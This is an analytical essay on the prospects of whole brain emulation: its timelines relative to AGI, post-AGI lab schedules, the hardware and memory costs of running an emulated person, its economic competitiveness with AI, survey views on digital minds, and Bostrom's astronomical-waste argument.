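Going from a map to an emulation might not take as long for a human brain as for the worm's, since the worm is an awkward case and few people have worked on emulating it. By the time anyone maps a human brain, researchers may also have learned from smaller animals how to infer function from structure, but that requires more expensive data. Schons reports that recording and then scanning the brain of a single zebrafish larva has cost more than $10 million since 2019.

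In Sandberg's model, cheaper mapping brings forward only the date when scanning is ready. If scanning were ready in 2036 but the rules of learning weren't understood until 2080, emulation would arrive in 2080. Forecasts based on mapping costs are therefore best read as the earliest dates at which a particular budget would be enough, and the slow progress in emulating the worm is a reason to expect human emulation well after those dates.

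### How earlier predictions turned out

The neuroscientist Henry Markram, who founded the Blue Brain Project in Switzerland in 2005, made the most famous predictions of a simulated human brain. In 2009 he told a TED audience that it was possible to build a human brain within ten years. By 2019 the project had simulated only small pieces of rodent cortex.

The Human Brain Project, initially led by Markram, began in 2013 with European Union funding and aimed to simulate a human brain within a decade. The following year, hundreds of neuroscientists signed an open letter criticising its narrow focus and management. The project replaced its leadership and shifted towards brain atlases, software and shared computing. It ended in 2023 after spending about €600 million without emulating even a mouse brain. A year later, the Fudan simulation reached the human brain's number of neurons, but its wiring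 was guessed, so it wouldn't have fulfilled Markram's prediction either.

Sandberg and Bostrom were more careful in their 2008 roadmap and didn't promise an emulation by a fixed year, but their earliest date for affordable spike-level computing, 2019, was too optimistic. They expected $1 million to buy 10^18 operations per second. Even at the reduced precision used for AI, that takes about 1,000 Nvidia H100 chips, which cost well over $10 million. The roadmap's broader claim that emulation "should be possible before mid-century" (quoted in Tech Brew, 2019) remains open.

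Other forecasts look decades ahead. Randal Koene, the chairman of Carboncopies, told Tech Brew that he would be "astonished" to see even a simple mouse upload within 20 years, and equally astonished if nobody emulated a human within a century. Eon plans to emulate a mouse by about 2028, which would prove his first prediction wrong. Eth, Foust and Whale (2013) studied whether human emulation was plausible by 2063 and thought one of the greatest uncertainties was whether engineers could build tiny probes to record from inside a living brain. One of the three, commenting on the Manifold question, says he has since become much more pessimistic about emulation arriving before AGI.

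All three predictions here whose deadlines have passed were too early. This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because two of them came from Markram, who was seeking money for his own projects, and forecasts of 2064 or 2125 can't be checked yet. The record is a strong reason to discount promises to emulate a mammal's brain within a few years, especially from people raising funds to do it, but a much weaker reason to move a forecast from 2060 to 2100.

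## Would advanced AI bring emulation soon after it?

Most forecasters now expect AGI well before human emulation. How soon digital people could exist therefore depends largely on how long emulation would take after AGI. Estimates of that gap range from six months to more than forty years.

### AI dates and emulation dates

Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), from the *AI 2027* group, give the earliest dates among recent AI forecasts. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, they predict that some company will probably have AI in 2027 that could replace all its human AI researchers, unless developers deliberately slow down. They give a 35–65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work will arrive before 2028. Their main evidence is an estimate by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, that Anthropic is making AI progress about twice as fast as it used to, mostly because of AI.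 Three months earlier, the group's most aggressive forecast gave less than a 4% chance of such a large speed-up by November. Since the group's forecasts changed this much in three months, they could easily change again.

The most distant dates come from the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), a survey of AI experts and people with excellent forecasting records. Under its demanding definition of AGI, a commercial system must outperform a professional at the 90th percentile on at least 90% of the tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, and cost no more than five times as much as human labour. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that such a system existed. The table shows the median dates if that happens, alongside other forecasts for AI and emulation.

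| Forecast | What arrives | When |
|---|---|---|
| Lifland and colleagues | AI that can automate all white-collar work | 35–65% chance before 2028 |
| Metaculus | The first general AI system | 2030 |
| Forecasting Research Institute, superforecasters | AGI by the demanding standard | 2047 |
| Forecasting Research Institute, experts | AGI by the demanding standard | 2050 |
| Schons | A generic human emulation | Late 2040s, if all goes well |
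| Metaculus | Emulation of a full human brain | 2073 |
| Surveyed neuroscientists | An emulation that behaves just like the original | 2125 |

Only the institute's dates overlap with any of the emulation dates, and there are good reasons to think the institute's dates are too late. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared 18 months of forecasts with what happened and found that superforecasters had underestimated AI progress the most, though AI experts had underestimated it too. The institute's panel seems to have done the same. It expected that by the end of 2026 AI could complete, with 80% reliability, software tasks that take a human expert three to four hours, but a model reached three hours and six minutes before the survey closed. AI could also do a great deal of neuroscience before it met the institute's standard, which covers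 every kind of office work.

Metaculus forecasters give only a 0.5% chance that mind uploading will happen before AGI. One reason to expect AGI first is that AI has far more resources. *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition*, a 2026 memo by the LessWrong user djbinder, notes that fewer than 500 people work specifically on brain emulation, while hundreds of billions of dollars are going into AI. *A case that whole brain emulation research is net harmful* argues that emulation requires solving almost every problem about the brain, whereas AI developers could benefit from solving some of them, so successful emulation research might improve AI before it produced an emulation. This argument is weaker if AI companies don't need neuroscience, and djbinder expects neuroscience to contribute little to AI progress. Emulation could still come first if governments halted AI development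 for decades, or if emulation received as much money as AI does now.

### Karnofsky's argument from faster science

The *Digital People FAQ* divides uploading into four tasks: observing and describing the key details of what a brain does, writing software that simulates them, running the software, and providing a good enough virtual body and environment. Karnofsky guesses that the first task is the hard one and that today's computers could already run the software. He sees no good way to forecast when neuroscientists will understand the brain well enough even to start, though they seem to him nowhere near it, and he doesn't base his expectations on the state of neuroscience.

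He nevertheless thinks digital people could arrive within a few decades, because AI could dramatically speed up all scientific research, including work on emulation. The argument doesn't depend on any one scanning method or theory of the brain, so a setback to one of them hardly weakens it. But it doesn't include an estimate of how long emulation would take after AGI.

MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025) argue in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* that AI able to accelerate research could drive a century of technological progress in a few years. The surveyed neuroscientists' median date for human emulation is 2125, about a century away. If neuroscience kept pace with the rest of technology, even their forecast would imply emulation within a few years of such AI.

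Metaculus forecasters evidently doubt that emulation would come soon after advanced AI. In November 2025, the forecast on will_aldred's question *Five years after AGI, will human mind uploading have happened?* (2024) was 1%. By October 2026 it had risen to 4.5%, with 85 forecasters. In November 2025, the forecast on a related question was 65% for widely available radical life extension within the same five years, so forecasters don't seem to think biology in general will stay slow. They may think emulation is a much harder problem, or that few people will want it so soon. The question covers only whether uploading will have happened, so the forecasts don't show which explanation is right.

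### A schedule for the years after AGI

The memo by djbinder contains the most specific estimate of the gap between advanced AI and emulation. It assumes that superintelligent AI has made tracing neurons in images, designing experiments, writing software and all the other purely intellectual work almost free, leaving three physical steps.

| Step | What it involves | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Rules for neurons | Growing neurons, measuring how they change, and confirming the results on a new batch | 3–12 months |
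| Trials on mice | Scanning and emulating at least one mouse brain, comparing it with real behaviour and correcting mistakes | 2–4 months |
| Human scan | Preparing, imaging and reconstructing one human brain | 2–4 months |

The first step is slow because each batch of neurons needs one to three months to mature. If computer simulations of the cell's chemistry work well, researchers might need only two batches, one to derive the rules and one to check them, which would take three to six months. If they have to rely on physical experiments, djbinder expects three or four batches over six to twelve months.

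The steps have to happen mostly in this order. A team can't test a mouse emulation until it has some rules to run it with. It also shouldn't scan a person until the mouse trials have shown that the scans record everything necessary, because scanning destroys the brain.

Some of the preparation can overlap, however. A team could scan mouse brains and build microscopes while still working out the rules. That may be why djbinder's best case is about six months, even though the shortest times in the table add up to seven months. The longest add up to 20 months.

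The six-month case also requires simulations to replace most experiments, every step to succeed the first time, and about $10 billion of equipment, mostly microscopes. One of the hypothetical fast microscopes would take 16,000 years to image a human brain, so finishing in three months would take 64,000 of them. Manufacturers currently make only a few hundred comparable research microscopes a year. Djbinder thinks factories could produce enough, because the instruments are fairly simple, but that the supply of components would limit how fast.

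Extra equipment can't shorten every part of the scan. Technicians would cut the brain into about 1.2 million blocks, each a cubic millimetre. Each block would take four to five days to process, most of it spent waiting for gels to set and stains to soak in. Robots could treat thousands of blocks at once, but the chemistry for each would take just as long. Djbinder estimates that chemical preparation would take several weeks however much money was available.

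There are several reasons to expect the work to take more than six months. Mistakes in the rules for learning might show up only after months, and even if an emulated mouse could run faster than real time, the team would still have to wait for the living mice used for comparison. A careful team might also want to test the method on monkeys. Each failure would add weeks or months, and the team might have to scan another animal to find the cause.

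Djbinder gives two different estimates of the total time. In the body of the memo, Djbinder estimates at least about one year and says the work could easily take longer. In the summary, Djbinder says emulation could arrive "several years after AGI", but probably not several months after. The estimates may differ because the detailed schedule relies on superintelligence, while the summary counts from AGI. Metaculus forecasters expect superintelligence 28 months after the first weak form of AGI. Adding 12 to 20 months for the physical steps gives a gap of between three and four years from weak AGI to emulation. That total is very uncertain, since the forecasters' range for the time from weak AGI to superintelligence alone runs from about eight months to almost ten years.

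### What AI has already removed

Schons expects AI to help less. He agrees that it will provide "extraordinary acceleration in some places", but doubts that these gains will multiply across dozens of interdependent steps. Much of the work involves handling living or preserved tissue, where chemistry limits the speed. Some of the skills take years of practice at the bench to learn. Expensive equipment and the ethics of using human brain tissue add delays. Djbinder quotes this passage and broadly agrees with it as a forecast for the years before AGI. The two disagree less than their dates suggest, because djbinder's schedule starts with much more capable AI than Schons has in mind.

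Neuron tracing is the clearest example of AI removing an obstacle. PATHFINDER, Google Research's tracing system, proposes ways to join the fragments of a neuron. It then uses a neural network trained on thousands of human-checked neurons to assess whether the result has plausible branches, curves and proportions, and rejects the join if it doesn't.

Schons writes that PATHFINDER cuts human proofreading about 80-fold. In *Accelerating Neuron Reconstruction with PATHFINDER*, Januszewski, Templier and colleagues tested it on the output fibres in a sample of mouse cortex, where it made about a tenth as many errors as the best earlier system. They report that it reduces proofreading by "up to 84×" compared with earlier estimates for a whole mouse brain. The 80-fold saving is a projection from a small sample, because nobody has yet proofread a whole mouse brain by either method.

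Proofreading a mouse brain would still take a great deal of work. At the speed Schons reports, one person using PATHFINDER can proofread 67,200 cubic microns of tissue an hour. A mouse brain contains about 5 × 10^11 cubic microns, so proofreading it would take 7.4 million hours, or about 3,700 years of full-time work. According to *AI generated synthetic neurons speed up brain mapping*, a news summary of later work at Google, training PATHFINDER partly on artificial neurons reduced its errors by 4.4%, which would save 157 person-years on a mouse brain. If the time saved is proportional to the errors removed, the whole job would take about 3,600 person-years, which is close to the first estimate.

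This helps to explain why proofreading remained a problem after PATHFINDER appeared in May 2025. That October, *Autoproof* (Huang, Katz et al., 2025) still called the cost of manual correction "the current bottleneck" in mapping brains with electron microscopes. Huang, Katz and their colleagues work at Janelia, one of the leading centres for this research, and were developing their own AI system to reduce that cost.

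The cost of the whole project also falls by a smaller factor than the cost of proofreading. At the midpoints of Wellcome's estimates for a mouse map, cutting the cost of proofreading 80-fold reduces it from $14 billion to $175 million, which leaves imaging, at $250 million, as the larger expense. The total therefore falls 34-fold, from $14.25 billion to $425 million.

### The limit on a partial speed-up

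Computer engineers know this effect as Amdahl's law. If a share p of the work becomes s times faster and the rest stays the same, the whole becomes faster by a factor of

1 / ((1 − p) + p/s)

In the mouse example, p is about 0.98 and s is 80, which gives the 34-fold saving. As AI improves part of a project, the rest soon makes up most of the total. If AI accelerated 80% of a project without limit, that 80% would take no time, but the remaining 20% would take as long as before, so the project would finish only five times faster.

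Suppose emulating a human brain would take 20 years without advanced AI, which is close to Schons's optimistic estimate. The table shows how long it would take with AI, depending on what share of those 20 years AI could affect.

| Share of the time that AI speeds up | That part becomes 10 times faster | 100 times faster | Instant |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 11 years | 10.1 years | 10 years |
| 80% | 5.6 years | 4.2 years | 4 years |
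| 95% | 2.9 years | 1.2 years | 1 year |

Making AI faster helps little beyond a certain point. With a share of 80%, going from 10 times faster to 100 times faster saves less than a year and a half, and going from 100 times faster to infinitely fast saves about two months. Raising the share from 80% to 95% saves much more.

Djbinder's estimate of about a year would require AI to cut the 20 years by at least 95%. If laboratory work accounts for half of that time and AI can't shorten it, emulation would take a decade. This calculation depends on each task's share of the time, which can differ from its share of the cost. Proofreading is most of the cost of a mouse map, but it would take only a small part of the time if enough people worked on it at once.

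### Could AI shorten the laboratory work too?

The formula holds laboratory time fixed, but AI might also shorten it. If AI made the intellectual 80% of the 20-year programme instant, the remaining laboratory work would take four years. Robots could cut that to two years by doubling the speed of the work, or to one year by making it four times faster.

Robots could achieve much of this by running more experiments at once. A laboratory that ran 40 experiments one after another, each lasting three months because the neurons need that long to grow, would take ten years. If AI planned the work so that ten experiments could run at the same time, the laboratory would finish in four rounds, or one year, even though the neurons grew no faster. The work cannot take less time than the longest chain of experiments in which each depends on the result of the one before. Djbinder's two to four batches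 of neurons are in effect a guess that this chain is short.

AI might also find methods that need less laboratory data, such as inferring what neurons do from their structure and molecules. Simulating the molecules in a synapse could replace some experiments. Djbinder estimates that with current algorithms a simulated measurement costs 1,000 to 10,000 times as much as a physical one, but thinks AI has more room to improve the simulations.

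Better ways to scan a brain seem less likely. X-rays can already image preserved brain tissue without slicing it, at a resolution finer than 40 nanometres, but only in samples tens of microns across. At the present speed, scanning a human brain this way would take millions of years. Djbinder doubts that even superintelligence could find a fundamentally better method, because any method must collect petabytes of information from details about 15 nanometres wide throughout more than a litre of tissue. This is a reasonable argument against scanning a living brain with something like an MRI machine, but a weaker one against unfamiliar technology such as tiny machines inside the brain. Djbinder also admits to not having tried very hard to think of alternatives.

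The laboratory work could also be larger than expected. Schons mentions that an accurate model of a neuron might need hundreds of molecular labels instead of a few. Expansion microscopy can show four to six in each imaging pass. At five per pass, 200 labels would require 40 passes, which would raise the total from 16,000 microscope-years to 640,000. AI could help discover such a problem sooner, but the extra measurements would still be necessary unless AI also found a way to predict them.

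A gap of two to ten years seems more likely than one of six months or several decades, provided that AI becomes far better than humans at research and someone pays for the work. Six months would require almost everything to succeed at the first attempt, in a field that has not yet emulated a worm. The 43 years between Metaculus's median dates for AGI and emulation would require experimental neuroscience to stay nearly as slow as it is today, even with AI's help. On this estimate, if AGI arrived in 2030, human emulation would become possible in the 2030s. The first emulation could come later, because somebody would have to agree to die for the scan, and a government might want years of evidence from animals before allowing it.

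## Could emulated people compete with AI?

If human emulation becomes possible only after AGI, an emulated accountant will have to compete with AI that already does accounting. Her employer would also have to pay for the computers that run her. Djbinder, who drew up the post-AGI schedule for building the first emulation, estimates that cost at about $40,000 an hour, 200 times what a senior professional charges. At anything near that price, emulated people couldn't compete for ordinary work.

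### What it takes to run one person

The estimate starts from the more detailed of two brain models for which Zanichelli and colleagues calculated hardware requirements. The model divides each of the brain's 86 billion neurons into five compartments with Hodgkin–Huxley ion channels, and gives each of its 170 trillion synapses a supply of transmitter that runs down and refills. A straightforward program would update every neuron and synapse 10,000 times a second. In operations per second, that takes

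neurons: (8.6 × 10^10) × (3.45 × 10^6) ≈ 3 × 10^17

synapses: (1.7 × 10^14) × (8 × 10^4) ≈ 1.4 × 10^19

Synapses account for 98% of the arithmetic. An H100 performs about 67 trillion operations a second on irregular work like this, because its fastest circuits help only with the large, dense multiplications that AI uses. The emulation would therefore need about 209,000 chips for arithmetic alone. Fetching the data would take far more chips. At 16 bytes per synapse, the program would have to read 27 exabytes a second, which would require nine million.

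Nearly all of that computation is unnecessary. Neurons in the cortex fire only one to five times a second on average, so in more than 99.9% of updates no spike reaches a given synapse. An "event-driven" program updates a synapse only when a spike arrives, calculating how far the synapse has recovered since the last one. That takes about 100 operations, so a synapse that receives one spike a second needs 100 operations a second instead of 80,000. The neurons still need constant updating, so djbinder expects the total to fall only 10- to 50-fold. Using lower-precision numbers as well, about 5,000 chips could do the arithmetic, even with an allowance for long-term learning, which the original model leaves out.

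Memory then determines the cost, because the program must keep every synapse's state in memory even when the synapse is idle. Djbinder doubles the memory per synapse to 32 bytes to allow for learning, which brings the total to about 5 petabytes. Storing the numbers at lower precision reduces this to 3.5 petabytes. An H100 has 80 gigabytes of fast memory, so an emulation of that size would fill about 40,000 of them. The lower figures in the table also require pruning, or deleting the weakest synapses.

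| Case | Memory | H100-equivalents | Hourly cost at $2 per chip |
|---|---|---|---|
| No pruning | 3.5 petabytes | 40,000 | $80,000 |
| Moderate pruning | 2 petabytes | 20,000 | $40,000 |
| Aggressive pruning | 1 petabyte | 10,000 | $20,000 |

Nobody has shown that a detailed brain model would still work after losing so many synapses, so the central figure of $40,000 already includes an untested saving. The model could also be too simple. Zanichelli and colleagues warn that an accurate simulation of a neuron might need hundreds of compartments, and their model leaves out glial cells and neuromodulators (chemicals that adjust how whole groups of neurons respond).

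Other work supports the emphasis on memory. *The Cognitive Kardashev Scale* (2026) puts the brain's memory at roughly one petabyte (10^15 bytes), which would fill the memory of 12,500 H100s. In *CerebroSim*, Feng, Lyu and colleagues (2026) simulated 86 billion simple neurons and 100 trillion synapses on LineShine, a Chinese supercomputer. The model needed so much memory that it required at least 4,608 of the machine's nodes, which together hold about 2.7 petabytes.

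Feng and colleagues also avoided storing synapses by regenerating a neuron's connections each time it fires. Their program assigns connections with a random-number generator, so the same starting number always reproduces them. In a smaller test, this method and a more compact index together cut memory use to 22% of the original. But the method works only because the wiring is random and never changes. It would not work for an emulated accountant, whose synapses hold what she has learned.

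### Why she would run at about human speed

The program advances in steps of 100 microseconds of simulated time, and every chip must finish its share of one step before any can start the next. With 20,000 chips, each one handles 4.3 million neurons and needs about 11 microseconds to calculate a step. Running at human speed allows 100 microseconds per step, five times human speed allows 20, and ten times allows 10, which is less than the calculation takes. Djbinder therefore sets the limit at about five times human speed. Hanson's ems run at up to a million times human speed, but even a hundred times would allow only one microsecond per step, slightly less than a message takes to make a single hop on LineShine's network.

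Djbinder's own figures suggest five times human speed may be too optimistic. At human speed, with each neuron firing once a second, the synapses generate about 11 petabytes of memory traffic a second. Twenty thousand H100s can move at most 60 petabytes a second, and a program that reads small, scattered pieces of data typically gets 10–30% of the maximum, or 6 to 18 petabytes. Pruning half the synapses would halve the traffic and allow roughly one to three times human speed.

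Hanson's assumption that an em's hardware cost is roughly proportional to speed also fails here, because a slow emulation needs as much memory as a fast one. An em who retired by slowing to a thousandth of human speed would save nothing unless someone moved her into cheaper storage between bursts of activity. At the cloud price djbinder uses, storing two petabytes would still cost $40,000 a month, as much as running her for an hour.

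### The price of an hour's work

An emulation running at five times human speed would do five hours of work in each hour of computing, so the cost per hour of work would fall to $8,000. The table compares this with other ways of getting a 2,000-word memo written, assuming the memo takes a person three hours.

| Worker | One hour of work | The memo |
|---|---|---|
| Emulation at human speed | $40,000 | $120,000 |
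| Emulation at five times human speed | $8,000 | $24,000 |
| Senior professional | $200 | $600 |
| Leading AI model | Depends on the task | 3 to 9 cents |

The AI figure covers only the text of the memo, about 3,000 tokens (pieces of words) at $10 to $30 per million. A model that read the client's files and reasoned at length might use a hundred times as many tokens, but the memo would still cost less than $10.

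These prices rule out the explosive growth that Hanson and Karnofsky expect from copied workers. In the simple model of such an economy, the workforce grows at a rate of W/K a year, where W is what a worker earns above running costs and K is the price of her hardware. If a chip costs $25,000, K is $500 million. Suppose that the accountant works without a break at five times human speed and bills $200 for each hour she experiences. She earns $8.8 million a year, so

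W/K = 8.8/500 ≈ 1.8% a year

At that rate the workforce would take about 40 years to double, even if electricity were free and the chips lasted forever. If a fifth of the chips wore out each year, the workforce would shrink by about 18% a year. An H100 draws up to 700 watts, so running 20,000 of them at full power would cost almost $10 million a year at eight cents per kilowatt-hour, which is more than she earns.

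For the workforce to double every year despite the wear, K would have to fall 50-fold, to about $10 million, and the electricity bill would have to fall in proportion. That is possible, but the calculation still assumes that clients pay $200 an hour. If AI did the same work for $2 an hour, K would have to fall to about $100,000, which is 5,000 times less than today. The economic explosion that Hanson's equations describe could still happen, but with AI workers instead of emulated people.

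### How far could the cost fall?

A well-known estimate suggests that matching the brain's performance takes much less computing than emulating it. Carlsmith (2020), in *New Report on How Much Computational Power It Takes*, concluded that 10^15 operations a second would more likely than not be enough to perform tasks as well as the brain, given the right software. Djbinder's emulation needs about 6 × 10^17 operations a second, even after the event-driven saving.

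Carlsmith consulted more than 30 experts and gave most weight to a count of the brain's signals. The brain has 10^14 to 10^15 synapses, and he thinks an average neuron fires 0.1 to 1 times a second, so 10^13 to 10^15 spikes reach synapses each second. At 1 to 100 operations per spike, that is 10^13 to 10^17 operations per second. He checked this against image-recognition software that classifies a picture in about a billion operations. People recognise about ten images a second, and scaling up from the small part of the brain that might do this gives 10^13 to 3 × 10^17. He calls some of the numbers in this second calculation "very made-up".

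Carlsmith estimated how much computing would be enough to do what the brain does. He deliberately did not require a system's internal workings to resemble the brain's, as an emulation's must. An AI developer could therefore save the whole difference between 10^15 and 6 × 10^17 operations a second, while someone copying a particular accountant might save little of it. His estimate also leaves out memory. At the rate djbinder uses, about 15 H100s could perform 10^15 operations a second, but storing the accountant's synapses would still fill the memory of 20,000.

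Simpler neuron models have the same limitation. Zanichelli and colleagues report that the simplest spiking neurons take 4 to 40 operations per millisecond, while Hodgkin–Huxley neurons can take more than a thousand. Once the program is event-driven, neurons account for most of the arithmetic, so simplifying them could make an emulation faster. It would hardly reduce the number of chips, because nearly all the memory holds synapses. Using fewer chips requires fewer synapses, fewer bytes per synapse, or storage outside fast memory. LineShine has eight times as much ordinary memory as fast memory, and an emulation might keep idle synapses in the ordinary memory. That memory is slower, though, so the emulated person might then run below human speed.

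Distillation could save much more. It means training a neural network to imitate a larger or slower system, here the emulation. If the brain divides neatly into regions, developers could train a network on the spikes that enter and leave each one, which would quickly provide an enormous number of examples. If they could use only the emulation's outward behaviour, they would get far less training data from each hour of running it. Djbinder guesses that a distilled network could reproduce someone's next few seconds of behaviour at a reasonable cost, but is much less confident about months or years. Such a network might answer today's email exactly as the accountant would but fail to reproduce how a year of difficult audits would change her.

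To teach the network those slower changes, developers might have to run the full emulation long enough for them to occur. One year of experience would cost about $350 million at human speed, or $70 million at five times human speed, which would take ten weeks. The emulated person would also have to experience whatever the developers wanted the network to learn, including years that no one would choose to live through.

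Imitating the brain in small pieces could even increase the computation needed. Carlsmith discusses a neural network trained to reproduce the behaviour of one detailed model neuron. Using similar networks for the whole brain could take about 10^21 operations a second, well over a thousand times djbinder's figure. Large reductions would probably require replacing whole systems, such as vision, with software that does the same job differently, and each replacement would make the result less of an emulation.

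Cheaper chips will help, but memory improves more slowly than processing power. Zanichelli and colleagues compare a leading supercomputer from 2004 with one from the 2020s and find that processing power grew about 42,400-fold but memory only 540-fold. If the memory that a given budget can buy doubled every 2.2 years, roughly the pace of that growth over 20 years, an hour of an emulation's work would cost the same as a professional's, $200, in 12 to 17 years. Specialised chips might reach that price sooner. Intel's Hala Point, built from brain-inspired, event-driven chips, holds 1.15 billion neurons and 128 billion synapses, so about 1,300 of these machines would have enough synapses for a human brain.

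The $40,000 figure therefore reflects costs at one point in time, and a hundredfold reduction within two decades seems plausible without any change in the basic approach. That would make an emulated accountant competitive with a biological one, but it would do much less to make her competitive with AI, which runs on the same chips and doesn't have to reproduce a particular person's synapses.

### Would anyone hire her?

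In *Digital people*, Robert Long asks why anyone would use a detailed copy of a human for economic work if AI were already good enough to make such copies possible. An emulation may have to simulate a lot of messy biology, whereas an AI system can answer the phone or send emails in whatever way works best. Long calls this argument speculative and says he hadn't checked how Hanson might reply.

Hanson's best reply is that ordinary human minds are more useful than they look, because distraction and friendship help people work well. That might justify a modest premium, but the gap on the memo is at least a thousandfold. Djbinder adds that the brain evolved under constraints that engineers don't share, and that much of its activity has nothing to do with abstract thought, all of which a faithful copy would inherit.

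Comparative advantage may help biological people find work even if AI is more efficient, just as a poor country can export goods that a rich one could make more cheaply. Biological people exist whether or not anyone hires them. It doesn't help emulations much, because they need hardware that could be doing something else. The 20,000 chips that run one emulated accountant could run between 1,250 and 2,500 copies of a leading AI model. Anyone who hired her would have to value her work more than everything those copies could do.

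Some jobs might meet that condition because the client wants a human, or a particular person. A patient might insist on a human therapist, or a family firm might want its late founder to stay on the board. But a living person could do most jobs that merely require a human, for much less money.

People may want emulation for reasons that don't depend on wages and that competition from AI doesn't weaken. Long mentions immortality. A dying woman who wants to go on living as herself gains nothing from an AI that does her job better. Others may want to keep a say in how the world develops over centuries, or to think fast enough to follow what AI is doing, though the speed limits would frustrate them at first.

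Price would still limit how many people acted on them. At $2 per chip-hour, running one person continuously costs about $350 million a year, which only governments and billionaires could afford. A thousandfold fall in price would bring this to $350,000, and a ten-thousandfold fall to $35,000. Someone who mainly wants to survive could have her scan stored until the price falls, since the file doesn't age.

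The supply of chips is a stricter limit. Djbinder uses the *AI 2027* group's projection of 40 million H100-equivalents in the world by the end of 2026. If all of them were used only for emulation, they could run 2,000 people. A billion emulated people would need 20 trillion H100-equivalents, half a million times that stock. A large population of such emulations would require much better methods and an enormous expansion of industry, and would probably come well after the first emulation.

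### What the 2025 survey found

Respondents to Caviola and Saad's survey also expected AI to come before emulation, though they were judging which would have experiences first, not which would be the cheaper worker. Caviola and Saad recruited 67 people in February and March 2025 through research groups on digital minds, academic networks, AI research and policy organisations, and professional contacts. They also wrote to people who had published on consciousness and AI welfare. The respondents were 18 researchers on digital minds, 18 specialists in AI research and policy, 7 professional forecasters, 20 philosophers, cognitive scientists and other academics, and 4 people who claimed no specific expertise.

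The survey asked participants to count only digital minds that could be benefited or harmed at least about as much as a typical human, which would probably exclude an emulated fly. Participants rated brain simulations as the computer systems most likely to be capable of experience, but gave them a median probability of only 15% of being the first digital mind, compared with 50% for machine-learning systems. They rated other designs, such as brain-inspired chips and quantum computers, almost as likely as brain simulations to be capable of experience, at 85%, but gave them only a 10% chance of being first.

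Participants explained the difference by noting that machine-learning systems already exist and attract far more money, whereas large brain-simulation projects have failed to meet their goals. One comment was that emulations would come first only if machine learning stalled. Another was that the desire for uploading gives people a reason to develop conscious emulations, the same non-economic motive Long identified.

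Brain simulations could have a 15% chance of being the first digital minds and a much higher chance of existing eventually. Someone who expected conscious AI by 2040 should give simulations a low probability of being first, even if they were certain that simulations would arrive in 2060. Participants gave a median of 40% to some kind of digital mind existing by 2040, so many of them probably reasoned this way. The question also covered simulations of animal brains, so 15% overestimates the chance that the first digital mind will be an emulated human.

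The survey's forecasts of rapid population growth don't transfer to emulations either. Participants had to assume that the first digital mind would be a machine-learning system created by 2040. Their median forecast was that within five years of its creation, digital minds would together have as much capacity for welfare as a billion humans. One participant justified a forecast of fast growth by assuming that each mind would need 10^15 operations a second, and a trillion minds 10^27. An emulation would need hundreds of times as many operations a second, as well as all the memory.

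### Digital people who aren't emulations

These costs are less of a problem for Karnofsky's forecast than for Hanson's, because Karnofsky's digital people don't have to be emulations. Under the broad definition in the *Digital People FAQ*, an efficient AI accountant could count as a digital person if it had experiences and deserved moral consideration. Because it would itself be an AI, it would have no trouble competing with other AI systems.

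Whether digital people would do much of the work therefore depends on whether ordinary AI is conscious. Long thinks AI systems that are less like humans are less plausibly conscious. If they aren't conscious, the cheapest workers wouldn't be digital people, and digital people, being more expensive, would have few jobs. But the survey's participants give machine-learning systems a 70% chance of being able to have experiences in principle. If the participants are right, it is quite possible that digital people would do most of the world's work without anyone having scanned a brain.

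A digital worker with rights could refuse a task, demand time off or object to being switched off, all of which would raise the cost of employing it. A company choosing between two equally capable systems would have a financial reason to prefer the one without experiences, or at least the one that the law treated as having none. The law could therefore affect the number of digital people as much as the price of computer memory does.

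Many cases could fall between the faithful copy and the unfamiliar AI. Suppose a company replaces the emulated accountant's visual system with ordinary software, then her control of movement, then whatever else her job doesn't require. Each change makes her cheaper to run and less like the woman who was scanned. If the company stops early, her friends will still recognise her, but she'll probably be too expensive to employ. If it continues until she can compete with AI, she might no longer remember her friends, though she may still be a digital person in Karnofsky's sense.

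## What does the scenario imply for long-term priorities?

The scenario illustrates how large and lasting the effects of transformative AI could be, even if emulated people would be too expensive to employ or nobody ever emulates a brain. As a forecast, it gives funders a reason to support particular projects, such as drafting laws for copied people, only to the extent that digital people are likely.

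### Where Karnofsky relies on each use

Karnofsky's central argument relies on digital people only as an illustration. In the summary page for Cold Takes' *The "most important century" blog post series*, he calls them a "concrete, easy-to-visualize example", and he writes in the *Digital People FAQ* that thinking about them helps build intuitions about how productive advanced AI could be. For someone who already accepts that AI systems could do research, copy themselves and run at high speed, removing digital people would weaken the argument very little.

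In an interview with the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, *Holden Karnofsky on the most important century*, Karnofsky argues that if a digital civilisation could eventually exist, most of the people anyone can help are future digital people. This argument and his claim that the first digital people could have a lasting influence both depend on digital people being possible, so a reader who thinks they are impossible should reject both.

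The difference affects which projects are worth funding. Suppose one legal project would help only emulated people, and another would help any digital mind. If, for illustration, we use the 8% chance that emulated people become numerous and a 50% chance that some kind of digital mind does, the first project would have to do more than six times as much good, if needed, to be worth as much as the second.

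### The argument from numbers

Much of the case for caring about digital people comes from how many of them there could be. Bostrom (2003), in *Astronomical Waste*, estimated how many people the Virgo Supercluster, the group of galaxies that includes ours, could support. He assumed 10^13 stars, computers that could draw 10^42 operations a second from each star, and 10^17 operations a second to simulate one person:

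10^13 × 10^42 ÷ 10^17 = 10^38 people at a time

If each life lasts about a century, every century of delay in settling the supercluster means the loss of 10^38 potential lives, or about 10^29 a second. Bostrom also made an estimate for biological humans, for readers who doubt that software can be a person. Ten billion people around each star would make 10^23 people at a time, and each second of delay would mean losing more than 10^13 potential lives.

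Karnofsky cites these estimates for a rough sense of scale and calls them extremely speculative. The digital figure could be far too high, since it ignores memory, which djbinder estimates is most of the cost of running an emulation. But even if it were a million times too high, there could still be a billion times as many digital people as biological ones.

The next step is to multiply the number of future lives by the change in the probability that they will exist. If a project raised the chance of a good future with 10^38 people by one in 10^28, its expected benefit would be 10^10 lives, more than the number of people alive today. On this reasoning, almost any effect on the long-run future outweighs any present concern.

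Bostrom concludes that safety matters far more than developing technology quickly. Galaxies last for billions of years. A delay of 10 million years would use up only 1% of a billion-year future, whereas an existential catastrophe (extinction, or a permanent and drastic loss of potential) would destroy nearly all of it. He therefore calculates that reducing existential risk by one percentage point would justify a delay of more than 10 million years.

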